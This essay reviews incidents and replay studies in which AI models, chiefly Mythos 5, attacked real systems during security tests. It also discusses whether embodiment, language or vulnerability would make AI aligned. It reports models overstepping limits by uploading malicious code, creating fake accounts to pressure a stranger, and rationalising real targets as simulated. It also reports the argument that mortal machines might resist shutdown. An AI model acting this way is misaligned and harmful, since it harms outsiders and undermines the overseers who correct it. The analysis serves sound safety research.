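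A model might have had good reason to expect a simulation. It had been told in its instructions that it was in one, and many of Claude's training tasks take place in simulated surroundings. But enough contrary evidence should outweigh even a strong expectation. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its surroundings are simulated, then encounters independent signs that are each ten times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. The probability that its surroundings are real is about 9 per cent after one sign and 91 per cent after three.

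Mythos 5's answers changed in the opposite direction. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, the model acknowledged in about 88 per cent of its answers that they might. By the time it published the malicious program, it acknowledged this in almost none.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When it strengthened the signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. But its actions hardly changed, and it still reached outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays. When the results included an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the program by its original route, although in 22 per cent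 of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

The internal research model's behaviour depended on whether it took its target to be real. It had stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but it did so in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point. When researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, it stopped every time, and when they inserted one that the internet was simulated, it never stopped.

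Opus 4.7 correctly applied the concept of a real company to its target but misapplied the concept of permission. It had already identified the company as real, so a registration record showing a long-established business made no difference. The model interacted with the company's systems in 69 per cent of replays without the record and 67 per cent with it. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and most of those interactions only read pages or data. An explicit note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

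### Saying that an attack would do harm, and attacking

Another incident let researchers compare a model's judgments with its actions more directly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave models internet access during its own tests in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*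 (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed this run offline for the institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On a long task, a model periodically replaces its earlier work with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added as many as 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the project's owner was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

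With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) If the true rate of continuing were below 88 per cent, a result of 25 out of 25 would occur less than one time in 20, so the clarifications can't have had much effect. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 replays, though that is still a lot for an explicit instruction.

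The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions doesn't prove that it had the harm in mind while it attacked, because a question about harm raises the subject and the task doesn't. In the replays where a model attacked, its reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The chatbots that answered direct questions about dignity well but often overlooked it in practical problems may have failed in a similar way.

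The results also depended on the wording of the question. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the project's owner was real, answers and actions clearly differed for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but differed little or not at all for the others.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the owner was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 17 per cent, it argued that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the owner could not be a stranger. That follows only if the attack was part of the exercise. In 12 per cent, it took dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although the year was 2026.

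### Newer models

Both organisations then tested several models in simulated exercises. UK AISI used 100 scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic ran each model 150 times and counted any severely harmful act, including faking an identity.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (UK AISI) | Any severely harmful act (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
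| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted more kinds of acts and the program running its simulation tried to provoke them. But in both tests, the models Anthropic released after Mythos 5 did much better than Mythos 5. OpenAI's models got worse from one release to the next.

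A model can score low for reasons other than restraint. When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 held back, the main reason in their reasoning was a practical obstacle. The newer Claude models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, but they also suspected a test of their behaviour much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement.

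High scores are hard to interpret too. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was receiving were made up. In Anthropic's test, every model that did something severely harmful had correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake. We can't tell from these runs what the same models would do to a target they took to be real, but a model may treat "this is a simulation" as permission, which is dangerous if it can't reliably tell when the statement is true.

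### Confusion, training or indifference

Misunderstanding of the situation fits the behavior of the internal research model and Opus 4.7 best. The research model stopped when it wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, and Opus 4.7 mostly stopped when it learned that it had no permission. Mythos 5's mistake about dates may also have been a misunderstanding, because a model's training data end before its release and later dates can look invented. But misunderstanding doesn't explain why stronger evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did.

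Training that rewards finishing the task would explain why the mistakes favoured carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument about the software project's owner, all supporting the conclusion that the owner was simulated. The researchers knew that the owner was real, so they may have noticed bad arguments for the false conclusion more readily. The internal research model also seems to have continued partly because it had no acceptable way to stop. When Anthropic replayed the run with an option to end the exercise without penalty, the model took that option every time within four turns of losing its original target.

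Anthropic's training experiments give this explanation some direct support. Mythos 5's final training omitted a few exercises that taught models to respect limits, for example by rewarding them for accepting that a task was impossible. Early evidence suggested these exercises might make the model lazy, and staff found the version without them more usable. Anthropic later trained another version from the same midpoint with more exercises of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, it averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake. But biased reasoning didn't become more common as training went on, and the company found no single cause. Järviniemi and colleagues also call their own evidence about training indirect.

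The UK replays are the best evidence that a model's stated understanding may not guide what it does. Mythos 5's answers are not a reliable record of what drove its actions, so the replays don't show that it knew the truth and ignored it. Anthropic found that it acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when told that they would stay private, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Researchers also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. For 19 per cent of the actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tool's output described the surroundings as real. The tool can invent things, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

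These explanations can all be true of the same model. A model trained to keep going may interpret ambiguous evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and then act on that mistaken interpretation. This complicates Christiano's definition, under which a system can make honest mistakes and still be trying to do what its operator wants. It is harder to call a mistake honest if the system made it because it allowed the system to finish its task.

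### Whether more senses would have helped

More sensory input would probably have made little difference. Mythos 5 could reach the owner of the software project, a stranger, only through a website, and a human tester at the same screen couldn't have seen or heard the owner either. A camera in the room would have shown computers that look the same whether the network beyond them is real or copied. Mythos 5 already had a correct clock and contact with real systems but explained them away, and it could have done the same with a video.

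After a lifetime of dealing with real people, a human tester would have needed strong evidence before deciding that this person was fake. That advantage comes partly from living in the world with a body, but a model might gain something similar from training that makes it treat people as real when in doubt. Some proposals would go further and give machines something of their own to lose.

Information helped most when it was explicit and recent. In another set of replays, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more turns since, although it could still read the reminder.

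## The claim that alignment needs a body

The proposal to give machines something of their own to lose is one version of a broader claim, that an AI system needs a body to be aligned with people. A robot that helps an old man take a bath has to understand that he wants to be warm but not scalded, and notice that today's water is too hot for him. It also has to care, at least in the sense that it counts the risk of hurting him against a plan even if nobody has forbidden the plan. The claim could mean, for example, that a body is necessary for caring but not for understanding, or the other way round.

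Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, argue that language models don't care about truth, and that a system can learn which facts matter only by living in the world and interacting with it. They cite a 1963 experiment in which one kitten controlled a carousel while another watched. Both saw the same things, but only the active kitten's vision developed normally. The passive kitten also had a body, but it couldn't control what it saw. A program can have that kind of control over files or web pages. Paolo and colleagues even count a router as embodied if it learns from the network traffic it manages. Much of their argument therefore supports interaction, which doesn't always require a physical body.

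### Knowing a value and noticing that it is at stake

Khamassi and colleagues make a more careful argument about understanding. They call a system weakly aligned if its training or instructions make it behave acceptably without understanding the value involved. A program can protect privacy this way by following a list of the kinds of data it must not reveal, but nobody could write a complete list of the ways to violate someone's dignity. For such values, they think a system needs strong alignment, which requires it to understand the value, reason about what people intend and represent what actions cause.

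Their evidence includes three chatbots' answers to four practical problems.

| Request | What the chatbot had to notice | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how often two servants should take turns holding up a picnic canopy | A person is replacing a missing pole | No | Partly | No |
| Write a lease for a house on an island after an earthquake | Every building still standing is unsanitary | No | Partly | No |
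| Suggest a pineapple recipe for fish from a freezer | The power was off for a week | No | No | Yes |
| Advise a mayor on funding two charities | The overall figures are misleading | No | No | No |

In the last problem, volunteers visit lonely people to help them feel that society respects their dignity. Among the elderly, 87 per cent of those visited felt respected, compared with 60 per cent of those not visited. Among the young, the figures were 100 and 98 per cent. But when the two age groups were combined, 88 per cent of those visited felt respected, compared with 94 per cent of those not visited, because most of the visits went to the elderly, who felt less respected in the first place. All three chatbots treated the combined figures as meaningful.

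A body wouldn't have helped with that mistake, and it probably wouldn't have helped with the others. ChatGPT could explain that thawed and refrozen fish is unsafe, but it didn't connect the power cut with this fish. Copilot did, though it has no body either. When the researchers asked whether anything would prevent the owner from renting out his house, all three chatbots mentioned the earthquake, so they had much of the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it.

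The weakest step in Khamassi and colleagues' argument is the inference that the chatbots lacked understanding. A cook who forgets about a power cut still understands food poisoning. They also report no human answers to the same problems, and people might disagree about the canopy. Kant's rule, which they rely on, forbids treating a person *merely* as a means, and serving at the picnic is already the servants' job.

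These chatbots are too old to show how current models would respond, but Mythos 5's attacks suggest that the gap between knowing and applying still exists.

Khamassi and colleagues also examined which words lay closest to the names of values in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. In an OpenAI embedding model, the nearest neighbours of "dignity" were sensible, such as "decency" and "honor". But "fairness" was slightly closer to "farness" than to "rightful", and "well-being" was closer to the old spelling "wellfare" (.58) than to "welfare" (.54). The researchers take this as another sign that models represent values differently from people. It may only show that spelling influences the embeddings of isolated words, and they did not collect comparable judgments from people.

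The paper doesn't claim that strong alignment requires a human body, or even a human way of thinking, but it expresses doubt that anyone could learn what dignity is from definitions and descriptions alone. According to the paper, people usually learn it by discussing stories, myths and personal examples in which someone's dignity is violated. That learning still happens mostly through language. The best argument that a body is needed is that someone who has felt humiliated may recognise the next humiliation even when nobody mentions dignity. The chatbots' mistakes are compatible with this idea but don't test it.

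### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that a body is only one source of grounding. They define intelligence by four abilities: having goals, predicting, understanding causes and learning from experience. They say prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text from text. The other three need a connection to something outside the symbols, because symbols alone don't make one outcome better than another or show what an action would change. A program on the internet can have such a connection, since it can try something, see the result and try again. In their example, an agent has to earn a certain amount of money online. A human partner transfers money and gets the agent past bot checks, but contributes no ideas.

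People can also tell a program which outcomes are better. In one common method of training chatbots, human raters compare answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Ma and Narayanan count this as grounding because the values come from outside the text.

How much human feedback can teach depends on what the people giving it have experienced. A rater who compares two sets of instructions for running a bath can say which is clearer, but hasn't felt the water in either bath. If an old man being bathed by a robot says "too hot" and the robot matches his words to a thermometer reading, it can learn what temperature is too hot for him without being able to feel heat itself. But a robot that learned about scalding only from complaints would have to scald some people before it learned to avoid it.

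Ma and Narayanan concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, but they argue that intelligence doesn't require such intuition. That is reasonable for an agent that earns money online. The argument is much weaker for a machine that serves people, because many of the things people want are physical, and text-trained models did worst on movement. Ma and Narayanan also treat caring as a human property that intelligence doesn't need. Even if they are right about intelligence, a machine might still need a body to care.

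### Language as a condition of alignment

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust alignment requires linguistic communication. The argument starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, which can arise whenever one person, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent. In the standard model, conflicting interests cause no trouble if the agent has no private information, because the principal can write a contract that makes the agent do exactly what the principal would have done.

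An agent can fail to do what its principal wants even when their interests are identical, because it may lack information. Suppose the principal thinks of a number from one to ten, and both players win a prize if the agent guesses it. The agent will guess wrong nine times out of ten unless the principal can communicate the number. LaCroix concludes that misalignment is primarily a problem of information. Simple signals may be enough to convey simple wants, but complex wants need language, because people can combine words to describe what they want as precisely as they like.

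Watching what people do is a poor substitute for asking them what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour is consistent with many different wants. LaCroix adds that asking is faster, and that there may be no time to watch when the stakes are high.

The weakest premise is that information matters more than conflicting aims. The contract works only if its rewards and penalties influence the agent and somebody can enforce them. LaCroix acknowledges that the economic result comes from an idealised model, and he lists mismatched objectives as a separate cause in his own definition of the alignment problem. More information also doesn't always change behaviour. For example, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person hardly affected what it did.

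LaCroix doubts that language models meet the condition, because they learn the form of language without its meaning. But he allows that functional understanding, the ability to use language correctly, would be enough to solve some alignment problems. Text-only models have shown some of this ability by working out what people are asking for indirectly. His argument doesn't require the listener to have a body, though a body might help with wants that people can't put into words.

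### From mortality to care

None of these arguments explains why a machine that understood someone's wants would do anything about them. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to derive care for others from the need to stay alive. Co-author Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist, has long argued that feelings arise from how the body regulates itself.

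In this model, an agent has sensors, actuators (such as motors) and a policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. A fully embodied agent is part of its own environment, so events can change all of these. Heat can warp its joints, and a fall can crack its camera. The agent is vulnerable to the extent that such changes make it more likely to enter a terminal state, which it can never leave. An agent that faces terminal states is mortal. A video game character that restarts after each death is not mortal in this sense, because something outside the game world resets it.

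Physical things also wear out. A mortal agent that does nothing will drift towards a terminal state, so it has to keep itself in working order, which is called homeostasis. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that the best way to do this over a long period is to maximise empowerment, roughly the influence an agent's actions have over its future. In a simple world where nothing happens by chance, a standard measure is

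empowerment = log₂(number of different states the agent can reach).

A robot that can reach eight rooms has an empowerment of log₂(8), or 3. If it breaks down for good, it can reach only its current state, so its empowerment is log₂(1), or 0.

If a woman has a key to eight more rooms, the robot can reach 16 with her help, and its empowerment rises to 4. It therefore has a reason to keep her able to act. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that a vulnerable agent can't perfectly predict or control even its own body, so the boundary between itself and others isn't fixed. The robot may come to treat the woman as part of itself if she is reliable and works well with it, and protect her abilities as it protects its own.

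The weakest premise is that other people's abilities will be useful to the robot. The robot could also reach all 16 rooms by taking the key. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that gaining options by restricting others is "frequently maladaptive", because cooperation opens up more possibilities in the long run. That may be true of partners who have something to offer. But the old man in the bath has no key, and looking after him takes time the robot could spend on its own repairs. If he is confused, he also won't be a reliable partner. The argument is least convincing for the people who most need care, although the first use the paper mentions for such machines is care for the elderly.

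Having more options is also different from having what one wants. A robot that tried to increase the old man's empowerment might insist on strengthening exercises when he would rather stay in the bath.

### Tests with hungry agents

Christov-Moore and colleagues ran no experiments, but some of them had worked on related ideas. In 2019, Man and Damasio proposed using homeostasis and soft robotics to design "feeling machines", and in 2023 Christov-Moore and others presented artificial empathy as a way to prevent antisocial robots.

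Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a network to classify handwritten digits. The digits could raise or lower the network's learning rate, so it had something at stake in the task. When the researchers kept changing which labels went with which images, this network adapted better than one without the feature, especially when the changes were fast. The result supports the claim that vulnerability helps a system adapt to new conditions. It has no bearing on whether a vulnerable system would care about others, because the experiment included no one for the network to care about.

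Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested care more directly. They based their simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Two agents each have either high or low energy, and high energy drops to low with a probability of .1 at each step. Only one agent has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. Its hunger is measured by a quantity called drive, D, and its reward is

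reward = β × (D before − D after),

where β only sets the scale. D is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. With β at 1, eating when hungry earns 2.94.

An agent with only its own hunger to reduce rarely passed any food. Letting it observe its partner's hunger made no difference. It shared only when the researchers added half of its partner's drive to its own:

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner).

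With this extra term, feeding a hungry partner earned a reward of 1.47. An agent that couldn't observe its partner then passed food indiscriminately, while one that could observe it passed food mainly when the partner was hungry.

Having needs and knowing about a partner's needs were not enough to produce care. Yoshida and Man conclude that agents also need some motivation beyond their own homeostasis. Christov-Moore and colleagues count the result in their favour, because this extra motivation extends the agent's self to include its partner. But Yoshida and Man added the motivation themselves, and the argument holds only if vulnerable agents extend the self on their own. The experiment also didn't test an agent driven only by its partner's needs. In a game this simple, such an agent would have every reason to pass the food, and a machine could have such a goal without being vulnerable.

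Defenders could object that the partner had nothing to offer in return. In another version of the simulation, both agents could move and fetch food, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Agents without the extra term still didn't help each other.

But even this version doesn't quite test Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument, which depends on agents having a stake in the distant future. These agents had needs but little such stake. The reward for each fall in drive nearly cancels the penalty for each rise, so an agent's total depends almost entirely on how hungry it is at the start and end of the run. If its partner starves and the run ends while the agent is well fed, the agent loses almost nothing.

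In another simulation they cite, an agent gave up some of its freedom so that a pet could move around more, although nobody had given it the goal of helping. The agent aimed to keep its future as varied as possible. It helped when its representation of the world included the pet's state, because the pet's movements then counted towards that variety.

In a longer version of their study, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), Yoshida and Man found some support for the idea that a body helps with understanding. Each agent displayed its energy level as an "expression", a set of five numbers. By learning to read its own expressions, an agent also learned to read its partner's, and agents with the extra term began to share as they got better at this. The method worked because both agents turned energy into expressions in exactly the same way, so a battery-powered robot couldn't use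 it to read hunger in a person's face.

### Machines with interests of their own

One objection is that human beings have bodies and still harm one another. Khamassi and colleagues quote the philosopher Kathinka Evers, who points out that people are very good at interpreting dignity as something only one ethnic group has. Christov-Moore and colleagues can reply that they claim only that embodiment makes care possible. They can add that cruelty often harms everyone in the long run. But hunger and fear also give people reasons to hurt one another, and some who do never suffer any consequences. LaCroix can answer the same objection about language more easily, because he claims only that language is necessary. That claim is harder to make for every kind of vulnerability, since people who have never felt pain can still feel for those who have.

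A machine with needs may also put its own needs first. In Yoshida and Man's first simulation, when both agents are hungry, eating earns 2.94 and sharing earns 1.47, so even an agent that "cares" will feed itself. The researchers could reverse that by giving the partner's drive a weight above 1. In a real machine, somebody would have to choose that weight and make sure further learning didn't change it.

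Shutdown is a harder problem, because a mortal machine tries to avoid terminal states, and being switched off for good is one. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such a machine might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful system with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares people's priorities. They offer no evidence for either comparison. A robot that needs electricity and spare parts shares few needs with an old man, and the two may compete for electricity.

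Keeping a backup would make shutdown less threatening, but a machine that its owners can restore is not mortal by the paper's definition, so the argument for care would no longer apply to it. The argument would apply to a machine that nobody could restore, but that machine would also have the strongest reason to resist shutdown.

They suggest, more persuasively, that an agent that had directly experienced irreversible harm would become cautious about drastic actions. Such caution might have helped when models attacked real systems during security exercises. But designers could also teach it by penalising a program for permanently deleting files, without putting the program's own survival at risk.

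So far, researchers have tested these ideas mostly in simulations. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes a more recent agent that has to maintain a simulated body and learns to use language through social experience. The agent didn't face open-ended physical wear and damage, and the study leaves open how people would treat a machine whose requests and refusals help keep it running.

Paolo and colleagues also want embodied agents to prioritize their own continued existence and their ties to people. They expect people to align these agents by shaping their goals, as in raising children or training pets, but accept that the agents would still need oversight. Their own example, the systems that recommend content on social media, shows why. They consider these systems closer to embodiment than language models are, because the systems learn by interacting with people and their survival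 depends on holding people's attention. But they acknowledge that such systems can also encourage addiction.
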